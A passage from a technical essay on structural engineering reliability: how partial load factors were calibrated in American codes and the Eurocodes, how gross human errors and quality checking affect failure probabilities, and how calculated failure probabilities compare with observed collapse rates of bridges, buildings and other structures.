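Here Rᵢ* is the nominal resistance that gives design situation i exactly the target β, Rᵢ is the nominal resistance that the simple rule would require, and pᵢ is a weight for how common the situation is. Because the differences are squared, a beam that is too weak counts as heavily as one that is too strong by the same amount.

The weights were the team's best estimates, made without extensive data. The team assumed that the most common ratio of occupancy load to dead load was 2 for steel floors, with 35 percent of the weight, and 0.5 for concrete floors, with 45 percent. Tests showed that the exact weights mattered less than the range of load ratios they covered.

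The team set the final factors partly by judgment. Dead load is so predictable that its best factor was about 1.1, lower than in any code the team knew of. They doubted that the profession would accept so low a value, so they fixed the factor at 1.2. With that value fixed, the best factor for occupancy load was 2.10 for steel beams and 1.83 or 1.61 for concrete beams, depending on the grade of reinforcement, each with its own resistance factor.

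Designers needed one live load factor for all materials, and preferably the same one for snow. Both 1.6 and 1.7 led to reasonable resistance factors. The team chose 1.6 because it gave the material committees a little more room to adjust their resistance factors, so the combination became 1.2D + 1.6L.

The new factors barely change the required strength of a concrete beam with equal dead and occupancy load effects of 100. The old concrete code required 0.9R to be at least 1.4 × 100 + 1.7 × 100, or 310, so the nominal resistance R had to be at least 344. The new load factors give 1.2 × 100 + 1.6 × 100, or 280. With the fitted resistance factor of 0.81, R has to be at least 346.

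In the team's own comparison for steel, a resistance factor of 0.85 meant that a typical roof beam would need to be 4 percent stronger than before, while a typical floor beam could be 4 percent weaker.

*Probability Based Load Criteria* (Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues, 1982) presented the work to the wider profession, and the A58 committee adopted the load criteria in the 1982 edition of its standard. According to NIST, the criteria stayed essentially unchanged for the next two decades, while the American standards for steel, timber and concrete incorporated them by reference. A later project used the same approach to write design rules for highway bridges.

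### What an error in the statistics does

Calibration has a practical advantage when the statistics are wrong, and the beam from the earlier sections shows both the advantage and its limits. That beam has a load effect with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, a resistance with mean 200 and standard deviation 20, and a β of 3.54. Suppose that beams like it have served well, and that a committee takes 3.54 as the target for a new material whose strength varies by 15 percent instead of 10. The new beam's mean resistance, m, has to satisfy

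(m − 100) / √((0.15m)² + 20²) = 3.54

which gives a value of about 250. The new beam needs to be a quarter stronger on average to make up for its less predictable material.

Now suppose that the committee had misjudged the load, and that its standard deviation is really 25.

| | Old beam | New beam |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistance | 200 | 250 |
| Failure probability as calculated (load deviation 20) | 2.0 in 10,000 | 2.0 in 10,000 |
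| True failure probability (load deviation 25) | 8.9 in 10,000 | 4.3 in 10,000 |
| Increase | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |

The figure of 2 in 10,000 was badly wrong as a forecast for both beams, but it was more useful for comparing them. The committee wanted the new beam to be about as safe as the old one, and it is about twice as safe, because the extra strength that covers variation in the material also covers some of the unexpected load.

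The two ways of using a target also lead to different corrections once someone discovers the mistake. A committee that calibrates would recalculate the old beam, find that its β had always been 3.12, and adopt that as the target, which would lower the new beam's required mean resistance from 250 to 235. A committee that regarded 3.54 as a requirement in its own right would raise the new beam's mean resistance to 267.

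The error can also make the new beam less safe than the old one. If the new material were more uniform than the old one, with a scatter of 5 percent, a β of 3.54 would require a mean resistance of only 177. Under the true load, this beam would fail about 18 times in 10,000, twice as often as the old one. The committee would have allowed a slimmer beam because its material was reliable, leaving less spare strength for a load worse than expected.

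Calibration gives some protection against errors that the old and new designs share, but none against errors that concern only the new material. If the new material's strength actually varies by 20 percent instead of 15, and the committee was right about the load, the beam with a mean resistance of 250 has a failure probability of 26 in 10,000, thirteen times the old beam's.

### Other routes from practice to a code

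Siu, Parimi and Lind described a calibration scheme in *Practical Approach to Code Calibration* (1975), five years before the American team's work. Under this scheme, code writers first settle the form of the design rules, then set the factors so that a set of reference designs keeps predetermined levels of safety. They measured safety with an index based on means and standard deviations, and tried the method on the Canadian building code proposed for 1975, covering four construction technologies and eleven limit states. In Britain, the construction research association CIRIA dealt with the same problem in its Report 63 (1977), on rationalising the safety factors in structural codes.

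The Eurocodes rely on past practice even more directly. Under Annex C of EN 1990, code writers can either calibrate partial factors to a long experience of building tradition or derive them from test data and field observations using reliability theory. According to a note, the first method was the "leading Principle" for most of the factors in the Eurocodes at that time.

In the American procedure, by contrast, Ellingwood's team calculated β for old designs, chose a target from the results, and derived the factors from the target. A committee that takes its factors straight from tradition can skip the first two steps. For most factors in the first Eurocodes, then, a β of 3.8 was more a standard that analysts could use to check the rules later than a starting point.

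Tradition also varies between countries, and the Eurocodes let each country set many of the factors and loads itself. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated the effect of these choices in twenty countries, using values in force at the end of 2017. For a typical ratio of loads, β ranged from 2.9 for a slab of steel and concrete in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in Britain. Members under the most common occupancy loads matched the recommended values, but some national choices for timber, steel and composite members fell short of them. Masonry was at the top of the range, as it had been in the United States nearly forty years earlier.

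### The second generation of Eurocodes

Committees had far better tools for deriving factors from a target by the time they revised the Eurocodes. Most design standards still use simplified rules, however, and *Codes and standards for structural design* (Köhler, Sørensen and Ellingwood, 2025) reviews the research on how to calibrate those rules rationally.

Köhler and colleagues studied 810 design cases and found average values of β somewhat below the target of 3.8. They also measured how evenly the new rules spread safety across the cases. The standard deviation of β was 0.46 under the most demanding load-combination rule, and 0.39 and 0.37 under the other two.

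The study also calculated which load factors would bring designs closest to the target β. Its method resembles the American one, but it minimises the squared differences between each design's β and the target, whereas Ellingwood's team compared resistances. The factors for material strength were left unchanged. The best factor for permanent loads was 1.19 instead of 1.35. The single factor of 1.50 for variable loads was replaced by 1.60 for occupancy, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. With these factors, the standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

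This would be a large change for some structures. For a light roof with characteristic load effects of 100 from permanent loads and 200 from snow, the present factors give a design load effect of 1.35 × 100 + 1.50 × 200, or 435. The recalibrated factors give 589, so the roof would have to be 35 percent stronger. A heavy floor with 200 from permanent loads and 100 from occupancy would go from 420 to 398 and could be 5 percent weaker.

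The second generation keeps the factors of 1.35 and 1.50. According to Formichi's slides, JRC was cautious about the optimised factors because the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record of existing structures shows no urgent need for a change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. JRC also reported a milder alternative, with 1.20 for permanent loads and a single 1.75 for all variable loads, which would raise the design load effect on the light roof by only 8 percent.

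The second reason resembles the one Ellingwood's team gave for wind and earthquakes in 1980. In both cases, engineers calculated that some structures were less reliable than others, saw no sign of trouble, and kept the existing level of safety. Köhler and colleagues report no evidence of higher failure rates after some twenty years of the first Eurocodes, and conclude that people seem to find the performance acceptable.

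Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, defend the old factors on more specific grounds. Designers take wind and snow loads from national maps, which in several European countries show higher values than the weather data support. Existing factors meet the target when the calculation includes this bias, but appear too low when it is left out. Formichi, Landi and Croce think raising the factors on that basis would be unjustified and would waste material.

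This would explain much of the disagreement. Köhler's group assumed that the characteristic snow load has exactly a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in a year. If the value on a map is a fifth higher than that load, applying a factor of 1.50 to it is equivalent to applying a factor of 1.80 to the correct value.

But the defence holds only for countries whose maps are still biased. A country that corrected its snow map but kept the factor at 1.50 would reduce the safety of its roofs, even though both the map and the factor would look reasonable. Formichi and colleagues therefore argue that countries should account for the bias when they calibrate factors and define their maps.

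Calibration can also show that an inherited factor is too low. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) examined shear in concrete beams, the type of failure that had such a low β in the American study. The current Eurocode's factor on concrete strength was about 20 percent below the best value, which left too small a margin. The best factor was 1.53 for a modified version of the Eurocode formula, but only 1.36 for a rival formula that predicted test results more accurately. The more accurate formula can reach the same target with a smaller factor because the factor has less uncertainty to cover.

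Even proposals for reform start from the existing level of safety. Köhler's group presented its recalibrated factors as preliminary, and argued for recalibration mainly because uneven reliability wastes money and materials. They wanted to reduce the variation in reliability while keeping the average of the structures that Europeans were already building. Under their factors, a snow-loaded roof would gain strength and a heavy floor would lose some.

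## Gross errors and why the calculation leaves them out

Partial factors work only if the finished structure roughly matches a correct design, and sometimes it does not. In the winter of 2003, four main roof trusses in an exhibition hall in Jyväskylä, Finland, fell two weeks after the hall opened to the public. There was no wind, and the snow on the roof weighed a quarter of the design load. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano et al., 2007) reports that the collapse began in a joint that contained 7 of its 33 steel dowels.

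Ordinary variation is very unlikely to have made the joint this weak. If a joint's strength is proportional to its number of dowels, and the strength of correctly made joints follows a lognormal distribution with a scatter of 20 percent, the chance that a correct joint would be this weak is less than one in a hundred trillion. The joint was weak because someone had left out most of the dowels, and a distribution of the strength of complete joints does not include that error.

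Thoft-Christensen treats a gross error as a separate event that changes which probability model applies, rather than as an extreme value in the tail of the usual model. In one example, a steel member has an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre and an average load effect of 230, with standard deviations of 25 and 43. Its reliability index, β, is 3.02, and its failure probability is 1.3 in 1,000. If someone supplies a weaker grade of steel, with an average strength of 280 and the same standard deviation, β drops to 1.00 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 6.

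After an error like this, the member fails in a way its designer had at least checked for. Other errors lead to a kind of failure that nobody had considered. An engineer may not know that a slender beam can twist sideways under load, or the whole profession may not yet know that a certain kind of concrete deteriorates.

### What the failure surveys found

The best-known survey of failures is Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider's *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), carried out at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich. They studied 800 cases of damage supplied by insurance companies. For 723 of them, they recorded how the people responsible had treated the influence that set off the damage, such as a load. In 68 percent of these cases, people had overlooked the influence or considered it wrongly or insufficiently. In 22 percent they had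 recognised it and accepted the risk, and in the remaining 10 percent it was unclear how they had treated it.

Ellingwood's *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) reviewed a series of later surveys and concluded that errors, rather than random variation in loads and strengths, cause most structural failures and most of the resulting costs. Frühwald and colleagues combine figures from this review with a few others. Across nine surveys, 19 to 55 percent of the errors arose in planning and design, and 22 to 53 percent in construction.

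Those percentages describe when people made the errors, not the share of failures that errors cause. Some of the surveys could not have measured that share. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) analysed 275 cases, including 39 collapses, that North American engineers and public agencies had reported. Because the survey had asked for errors, it left out failures that involved none.

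A British engineer, A. C. Walker, studied building failures and judged that larger safety factors could not have prevented 90 percent of them. The other 10 percent had causes such as inaccurate design assumptions, deficient materials and foreseeable deterioration. Walker attributed none to an unfavourable variation or combination of loads, which the partial factors on loads are meant to cover.

Frühwald and colleagues collected 127 failures of timber structures, mostly in Scandinavia, Germany and the United States. When a failure had several causes, they divided it among those causes. Design mistakes accounted for 53 percent of the failures, mistakes during erection for 14 percent, alterations on site for 13 percent and manufacturing for 10 percent. Loads greater than the building regulations specified accounted for 4 percent.

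*Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, by Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, compares three Dutch collections of cases: one from a construction newspaper, one from the awards of an arbitration institute, and one from a confidential system for reporting mistakes.

| Survey | Cases with a known cause | What counts as an error here | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matousek and Schneider | 723 cases of damage | Someone overlooked or misjudged the influence behind the damage | 68% |
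| Walker | Building failures | A larger safety factor would not have prevented the failure | 90% |
| Frühwald and colleagues | 127 timber failures | Mistake in design, manufacture, erection or alteration | 89% |
| Terwel and colleagues, newspaper | 273 incidents | Mistake in design, construction or use | 83% |
| Terwel and colleagues, arbitration | 136 disputes | Mistake in design, construction or use | 93% |
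| Terwel and colleagues, confidential reports | 189 reports | Mistake in design or construction | 100% |

The shares are similar, but they measure different things. Walker's 90 percent includes 7 percent for causes such as unforeseeable misuse, sabotage and natural catastrophe, and another 5 percent for "others". Without these two groups it would be 78 percent. The Dutch researchers attributed some failures to force majeure, including those of swimming pools whose designers specified a stainless steel before engineers generally knew it was unsuitable. Thoft-Christensen would call that a gross error by the whole profession.

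### How case selection and hindsight affect the shares

The confidential system has a share of 100 percent because its purpose was to collect mistakes. There was no damage in 84 percent of its cases, while about half of the newspaper's cases were partial or total collapses. The source also affects who seems to be at fault. The main cause arose in the design phase in 61 percent of the confidential reports, most of which came from building inspectors and structural engineers, but in only 15 percent of the newspaper cases.

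Frühwald and colleagues found newspaper and internet reports of about fifty roof failures under snow in Germany and Austria in the winter of 2005–06, but could not obtain any investigation reports. They believe that in some cases nobody investigated, because the heavy snow seemed to explain the failure. If the survey had counted all fifty as overloads, the share of failures attributed to errors would have dropped from 89 to 64 percent. But a correctly designed and built roof should carry well over the snow load expected once in fifty years, so a proper investigation might have found errors in many of these roofs.

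Investigators may also be more likely to find the kinds of error they know best. One group of 18 cases came from SP, a Swedish testing institute with special expertise in wood quality. Manufacturing received 36 percent of the blame in these cases, compared with 10 percent in the whole survey. Owners who suspect a faulty product may be more likely to call SP, and SP's staff may be more likely to notice one.

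Hindsight adds a further bias, because an investigator who knows that a building has fallen will look for a mistake, and mistakes are common. The Dutch building industry makes an estimated 20,000 a year, while the three Dutch databases together contain 741 cases from more than twenty years. In at least 168 of the newspaper cases, people could have seen cracks or unusual movement before the structure failed completely, but many sound structures also crack and move. Terwel and colleagues warn that researchers seldom know how often the same warning signs and working conditions occur in successful projects.

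*Analysis of subjective assessments of structural failures*, which covers 23 major accidents, has a similar weakness. Its finding that human error was the dominant reason for the failures is based on subjective ratings made after the accidents had happened.

These biases make the exact share uncertain. *Structural safety* (Terwel, 2014) puts it at 80 to 85 percent, and *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) gives a range of 60 to 90 percent across many studies. Ren and colleagues also object that most investigations stop once they have found a human error. A wrong calculation may have got through because the project had no budget for a second engineer to check it, and an investigator who blames only the first engineer will miss this.

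### The total failure probability

The law of total probability combines failures with and without a gross error. If q is the probability that a structure contains such an error, then

P(F) = P(F | no error)(1 − q) + P(F | error) q

A reliability calculation covers only the probability of failure when there is no gross error, P(F | no error). Suppose this is one in a million per year, close to the EN 1990 target for ordinary buildings, that one building in a thousand contains a gross error, and that a building with an error has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. These numbers are illustrative. Among a million buildings, 1,000 contain an error, and about 10 of those fail each year. About one of the other 999,000 also fails. The total failure probability is therefore about 11 in a million per year, eleven times the calculated figure.

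If engineers made the calculated part ten times smaller, the total would fall by only about 8 percent, whereas halving q would cut it by about 45 percent. These figures depend on how common errors are. If only one building in 100,000 contained an error, the same tenfold reduction in the calculated part would cut the total by 82 percent.

In the original example, 10 of every 11 failures (91 percent) involve an error, which is close to the figure in several surveys. The share would be practically the same if one building in 100 contained an error and such a building had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, so the agreement does not confirm the values chosen for q and P(F | error). One can infer little from a survey of failures about how common errors are in buildings that stand.

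### What a larger margin can absorb

The 8 percent figure assumes that extra strength does nothing for a building that contains an error, which is often false. In Thoft-Christensen's steel example, making the member about 9.5 percent stronger reduces the failure probability by a factor of ten when the steel is correct. When the steel is wrong, the probability also falls, from 16 percent to under 7 percent. If extra strength helped this much with every gross error, the stronger design would cut the total in the illustrative example by about 60 percent instead of 8, a larger reduction than halving q would give.

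A margin can absorb a moderate overload or a moderate loss of strength, such as from a slightly thin slab or a few missing reinforcing bars, as long as the structure fails in a way that the designer has checked. No affordable margin can absorb larger errors. The joint in Jyväskylä would have needed nearly five times as many dowels to reach its intended strength. In 1977, the roof trusses of an American shop collapsed during construction under 7 percent of their design load because the builders had put up all the trusses before bracing any of them.

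Extra strength may also be in the wrong place. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, a change to a connection doubled the force on it, and the walkway that hung from it could carry little more than its own weight. The walkway fell under a crowd in 1981, killing more than 110 people. Stronger walkway beams would not have helped unless the connection had been stronger too. At an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall, Germany, builders used a glue that deteriorated in damp air, and the roof leaked for years before it collapsed in 2006. A thicker girder held together by the same glue would have had the same weakness.

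D. E. Allen, a Canadian researcher whom Ren and colleagues quote, called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". Walker's 90 percent figure supports this, but both statements are about buildings that failed. Surveys of failures record only the errors that existing margins did not absorb. They leave out buildings that stayed up despite a mistake, so they understate how many errors the margins absorb.

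Terwel and colleagues use this kind of protection to explain why Dutch residents face a risk of only about one death per 100 million people a year, even though errors are common. Real structures are usually stronger than calculated, which is part of their implicit safety, and many crack visibly before they fall. When large cracks appeared in a concrete deck at the Bos en Lommer plaza in Amsterdam, people left the shops, homes and offices beside it. Investigators then found serious flaws in the deck, and engineers fixed them before anyone was hurt.

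### Why codes rely on checking

Cost is one reason to deal with gross errors by having checkers look for them instead of by raising β. If one building in a thousand contains such an error, a higher β means paying for extra strength in all thousand, and that strength may still not be enough to protect the one with the error.

Thoft-Christensen tested this argument with a cost calculation. In the example, a structure's price rises with its strength, and a collapse costs twenty times the initial price. The expected cost is a weighted average of the costs with and without a gross error, as in the formula above. If fewer than 2 percent of structures contain a gross error, the most economical strength hardly changes, whatever the size of the error. At 5 percent, the most economical strength rises markedly for errors of moderate size. Even then, ignoring errors when choosing the strength changes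 the expected total cost by at most 15 percent. Thoft-Christensen concludes that under many conditions, engineers can choose partial factors separately from deciding how much to spend on controlling errors. The result depends on the example's assumptions, especially the cost of a collapse, and would be less reassuring for a structure whose failure could kill hundreds of people.

Code committees also lack the data to account for gross errors. A committee can measure the scatter of steel strength and choose a partial factor to match, but it has no comparable measurements for mistakes such as forgotten bracing. A partial factor also does not make mistakes rarer or smaller. When a committee calibrates by comparing new structures with old ones, leaving errors out of both calculations does little harm as long as the new structures are about as prone to errors as the old.

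The Eurocodes, like JCSS, therefore leave errors to quality assurance. The Eurocodes describe three levels of control: designers check their own work, colleagues check it under the firm's normal procedures, or an independent organisation checks it. More important structures need stricter control.

A few checks can remove most gross errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each check finds and corrects 70 percent of the gross errors that remain.

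| Additional checks | Buildings with a gross error, per million | Failures per million buildings per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 11 |
| One | 300 | 4 |
| Two | 90 | 1.9 |
| Three | 27 | 1.3 |

The third check prevents less than one failure a year per million buildings. In 1979, Andrzej Nowak similarly concluded, using a model that included the cost of checking, that one or two checks were best. Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers, who studied errors in structural design in Australia, later found that two checks were usually enough to make a design about as reliable as one without errors. These results describe checks that work, but a second engineer may rely on the same wrong drawing as the first and so find fewer errors than the table suggests.

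Checks can also fail even when someone notices a problem. In 2003, five balconies collapsed one after another at a new apartment building in Maastricht, killing two people (Terwel, *Balconies in Maastricht*). To save money, the builders had made the lowest balcony slab thinner, which left the narrow ridge under a heavily loaded column without proper support. They noticed cracks and added a steel bracket, but the ridge later broke. A court fined the engineer responsible for the design 22,500 euros for not properly checking the ridge detail and not investigating further after the cracks appeared.

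Terwel and colleagues think structural calculations under the Eurocodes generally lead to safe and even conservative designs, but that quality assurance fails too often. If they are right, a higher target β would strengthen the calculations, which already work better than quality assurance.

### Attempts to calculate the effect of errors

Some researchers have tried to include errors in the reliability calculation instead. In the 1970s, Rüdiger Rackwitz of the Technical University of Munich modelled them as extra random effects on loads and strengths. Walter Bosshard objected that errors also change how a structure behaves. An extra random effect could represent weak steel, but not a missing brace that allows a truss to fall sideways.

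Later researchers turned to human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make mistakes in particular tasks. Melchers gave 423 engineering students simple tasks, such as looking up a number in a table or doing a calculation, and counted their errors. Stewart later surveyed 25 small design tasks and found an average error rate of about 1.6 percent. *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* combines such rates into a model of a larger design task. The model's results agreed reasonably well with a survey of the whole task.

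To estimate q from an error rate for small tasks, the analyst also needs to know how large the errors are, whether they weaken or strengthen the structure, and how many remain after checking. If every design had fifty independent steps, each with a 1.6 percent error rate, more than half of designs would contain a mistake, but most of these mistakes would be harmless or someone would catch them.

*Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering* (De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri, 2014) models human error in the design of a concrete beam. It divides the design into basic tasks, such as consulting a rule or calculating a value. Each task has a probability of error, from about 1 in 80,000 for the most routine to 3 in 100 for one that requires the designer to work something out from scratch. A computer then simulates the design thousands of times. Whenever an error occurs,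 the simulation multiplies the result by a random amount and carries the wrong value forward. It then compares the strength of each beam with randomly chosen loads.

| Designer and checking | Failure probability, beam in a frame | Failure probability, single beam |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, checks own work | 11 in 10,000 | 52 in 10,000 |
| Experienced, supervisor also checks | 3 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
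| Inexperienced, checks own work | 13 in 10,000 | 54 in 10,000 |
| Inexperienced, supervisor also checks | 4 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

In this model, a supervisor's check makes failure three to five times less likely, while the designer's experience matters much less. De Haan and colleagues attribute the small effect of experience to the simplicity of the task. In another of de Haan's simulations, which Ren and colleagues cite, adding normal supervision to self-checking made failure only about 2.4 times less likely.

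De Haan and colleagues warn against using the probabilities as absolute values. They took the basic error rates from a method developed for operating tasks and halved them to fit design work. They call these rates "quite subjective" and say they need calibration against real cases. The model also leaves out construction, where many errors arise, and the ability of a real structure to redistribute loads when one part is too weak. The first omission lowers the calculated probability of failure and the second raises it, so it is unclear whether the results are too high or too low.

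Xin Ren has since tried to model the conditions that lead people to make mistakes. One of Ren's models adapts a method from the nuclear industry to simulate the design and construction of a floor. For the dissertation *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety* (2024), Ren used surveys in the Dutch construction sector to identify the conditions that matter most for each type of task. Experts then estimated how much these conditions affect the probability of error, after answering test questions that showed how good their estimates were. The test questions make the estimates more disciplined, but experts who do well on them may still be wrong about rare mistakes that nobody has counted.

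Researchers can also work backwards from known errors. Brehm, Hertle and Wetzel (2017), in *Influence of human error on structural reliability*, took real designs that contained errors and assessed how much the errors had reduced reliability. Such cases can help to estimate P(F | error), but not q, because the researchers chose designs they knew contained errors.

The calculation could also account for how strictly authorities control loads and materials. The heaviest truck that crosses a bridge depends partly on how strictly they enforce weight limits, and the strength of the bridge's concrete depends partly on how strictly they enforce material standards. An analyst could use a different load or strength distribution for each level of enforcement. This would be most useful for existing structures, where engineers can find out how well enforcement has worked. It would handle gradual differences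 in control much better than a single error such as a forgotten brace.

All these models need a list of possible errors, which cannot include kinds of failure that the profession has not yet discovered. The models are useful for deciding where to add a check, because that only requires comparing two ways of working. Adding an error term to a code's β would require a reliable value of q for a whole country's buildings, which none of these models provides. Terwel and colleagues judged in 2014 that combining human error with the Eurocode calculations did not yet give satisfactory results.

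### Floods and earthquakes as the main causes of collapse

Dirk Proske disputes that errors cause most collapses today. In *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (2023), he argues that floods now cause most bridge collapses and earthquakes most building collapses, and that poor design and poor quality control play only a minor role in industrialised countries. Germany lost at least 62 bridges in the July 2021 flood. Proske also cites a study in which lack of knowledge fell from more than half of the causes of bridge collapse before 1900 to almost none today, while natural hazards rose from 5 to 30 percent. Those figures support the trend, but 30 percent is well short of the "vast majority" Proske attributes to floods and earthquakes.

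Much of the disagreement may come from what each side counts as a cause. If a flood washes the soil from under a bridge pier whose foundations are too shallow, Proske would count the flood as the cause, while Matousek and Schneider would probably have recorded that the designer gave too little consideration to the river. Proske's account is consistent with both descriptions, since it treats a bridge's original design and construction as more important than maintenance in a flood.

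Failures of old buildings are harder to classify. According to Proske, only about 15 percent of Switzerland's 2.5 million structures have sufficient earthquake resistance by today's standards, because the design rules were inadequate until 2003. If an earthquake destroyed a house built in 1950, the cause would be neither an engineer's mistake by the standards of the time nor ordinary variation around a sound design.

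The two sides also count different structures. Proske considers the whole stock of structures, whereas many survey cases come from building sites. In Matousek and Schneider's survey, 58 percent of the damage occurred or was discovered during construction. The Dutch newspaper database records 43 deaths over 17 years, 38 of them during construction or rebuilding. Damage also includes much more than collapse. Among Matousek and Schneider's cases involving load-bearing structures, only 29 percent were failures with collapse.

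The method of counting can change the result. The German flood adds 62 collapses if researchers count bridges, but only one if they count events. Frühwald and colleagues counted at least twenty Swedish buildings with the same faulty glue as a single case.

To settle the dispute, investigators would need to record three facts about every collapse in a country: what triggered it, whether the load exceeded the design value, and whether the structure met the rules in force when it was built. They would then attribute a roof collapse under a quarter of the design snow load to error, even in a snowy winter, and the collapse of a sound bridge in a flood far beyond its design value to the flood.

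On Proske's reading, engineers would look for improvements in assessing rivers and earthquake zones rather than in checking drawings. The ordinary β calculation for a beam or column under its own weight, snow, wind and floor loads would regain little importance, because it does not cover a river washing away the ground beneath a pier.

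## Do calculated probabilities match observed collapses?

If gross errors cause most collapses and the reliability calculation leaves them out, structures should collapse more often than calculated. In the illustrative example with one faulty building in a thousand, the total failure rate was eleven times the calculated one. Proske (2018), in *Versagenshäufigkeit und Versagenswahrscheinlichkeit von Brücken*, quotes a general rule from a German textbook by G. Spaethe that the observed failure rate will be higher than the theoretical probability if the mechanical model is correct.

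Proske tested the rule by comparing published failure probabilities with records of collapses, first for bridges and then for other types of structure. For nearly all of them, Proske found the opposite of what Spaethe expected.

### Proske's comparisons

The collapse frequency is the number of structures that collapse in a year divided by the number that exist. For each type of structure, Proske compares the median of earlier studies' estimates of this frequency with the median of the failure probabilities that engineers have calculated. The 2023 paper covers eight types.

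| Type of structure | Median calculated failure probability per year | Median collapse frequency per year | Calculated divided by observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 2.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Dams | 3.46 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 5.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 8.14 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.30 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 |
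| Wind turbines | 1.23 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

(The paper prints a ratio of 2.50 for stadiums, but its own two figures give 8.5.)

The calculated median is higher than the observed frequency for seven of the eight types, and Proske puts the typical ratio at about 2. Nuclear power plants are the exception, but their observed frequency is hard to estimate. At 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ per plant per year, the world's 600 or so plants would have one such event about every 72 years, and the technology is only about 70 years old.

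Bridges have the best data. The 2018 paper draws on 14 studies, most of them about the United States. Most of the studies give between 1 and 30 collapses per 100,000 bridges a year for the period since about 1950. A few give less than 1, probably because most of these missed some collapses. The British figure is an exception, since it covers all the British data. It is almost ten times lower than the Swiss figure, and Proske suggests that Swiss bridges are more exposed to avalanches, rockfalls and flash floods.

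The studies also define bridges differently. A German standard includes crossings that span at least 2 metres, while the American minimum is about 6 metres. With estimates this far apart, a ratio of 1.7 between the two medians is too small to show that the calculations are cautious. If the published calculations are typical of real bridges, though, the ratio does show that the calculated probabilities are not hundreds of times too low.

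### The figures for buildings

Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, used 21 publications with calculations for snow, wind, earthquakes, fire, foundations, human error and general structural analysis. The calculated failure probabilities range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year. At the lowest probability, the world's two billion buildings would together average one failure every five billion years, while at the highest a building would be more likely than not to fail within a decade.

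Such extremes have little effect on a median, but the median still depends on which publications are in the set. The median of 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ matches the middle of the range in a single source, a 2008 paper by Cardoso, de Almeida and colleagues on simulation with neural networks. A few more papers with higher values, or a few more with lower ones, could have changed the median considerably.

Some of the inputs also don't fit the comparison well. Three of the 21 publications model human error, so the full set doesn't consist only of calculations that assume no human error. One of the three is the beam simulation by de Haan and colleagues, who warned against using their probabilities as absolute values.

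Another source is a 1982 paper by Ellingwood and Galambos, members of the team that developed the American load factors. Proske and Schmid list its range as 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.47 × 10⁻³, which are the failure probabilities for a β of 3.2 and 2.7. In the American calibration, such reliability indices covered a period of fifty years, but Proske and Schmid describe their values as annual. If nobody converted these two values to annual probabilities, they are up to fifty times too high.

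The count of collapses leaves out earthquakes and floods, so Proske and Schmid compared it with the calculations that leave out accidental loads. They divided the median of those calculations by the count, which gives the ratio of 3.2 in the table. The median of all the calculations is higher, at 6 × 10⁻⁴.

The observed frequency also rises when earthquakes and floods are included. From 2015 to 2020, earthquakes destroyed 30,000 to 115,000 houses a year worldwide, a rate 7 to 27 times the ordinary collapse frequency. Proske and Schmid multiply the ordinary frequency by 3 to 20 to account for earthquakes and floods. This gives an observed frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵, although the paper prints the upper value as 7 × 10⁻⁴, apparently by mistake. With the corrected figures, the calculated median is about 9 to 60 times the observed frequency, instead of 3 times.

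Collapse frequencies also differ greatly between countries and are high in several developing countries. Engineers often blame human error and a lack of training. If this is right, Proske and Schmid point out, a safety concept that excludes human error is of only limited use in those countries. It would also mean that the worldwide figure of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ combines places where errors cause many collapses with places where they cause few. Spaethe's rule might hold in the first group even though it fails for the world as a whole.

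### Strength that the calculation does not count

Leaving out errors makes the calculated probability too low. If it is still higher than the observed frequency, something else must be making it too high. Proske attributes the difference to implicit safety and treats the ratio between the two figures as a rough measure of that safety.

Part of this safety is extra strength. Engineers test beams without the floor slab that would help carry the load in a building, and they ignore some of the ways neighbouring parts hold a member in place. Load tests on real structures can reveal these reserves. Proske also includes quality assurance and other measures outside the calculation.

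In the 2024 thesis *On the edge of structural code development*, Teichgräber examines the same thing within the design rules and calls it hidden safety. The thesis builds on a 2022 paper that Teichgräber wrote with Köhler and Daniel Straub. To find the hidden safety in a load model, an analyst takes a structure designed with that model and calculates its failure probability twice, first with the code's own assumptions about the load and then with only the load's natural variation, leaving out the caution that the code adds. The hidden safety is the difference between the two results.

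The Eurocode's wind load, for example, is the product of four numbers, which represent the wind speed at the site, the terrain and height, the shape of the building, and its response to gusts. On average, the correct values are about 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 times the code's values. The product of these ratios is about 0.58, so the code considerably overstates the wind load on a typical building.

Teichgräber then calculated what would happen if designers kept the same partial factors but replaced the code's values with better ones from on-site wind measurements and wind tunnel tests.

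| Part of the wind model replaced | Average design strength compared with the Eurocode | Failure probability compared with the Eurocode | Extra factor on the wind load to restore safety |
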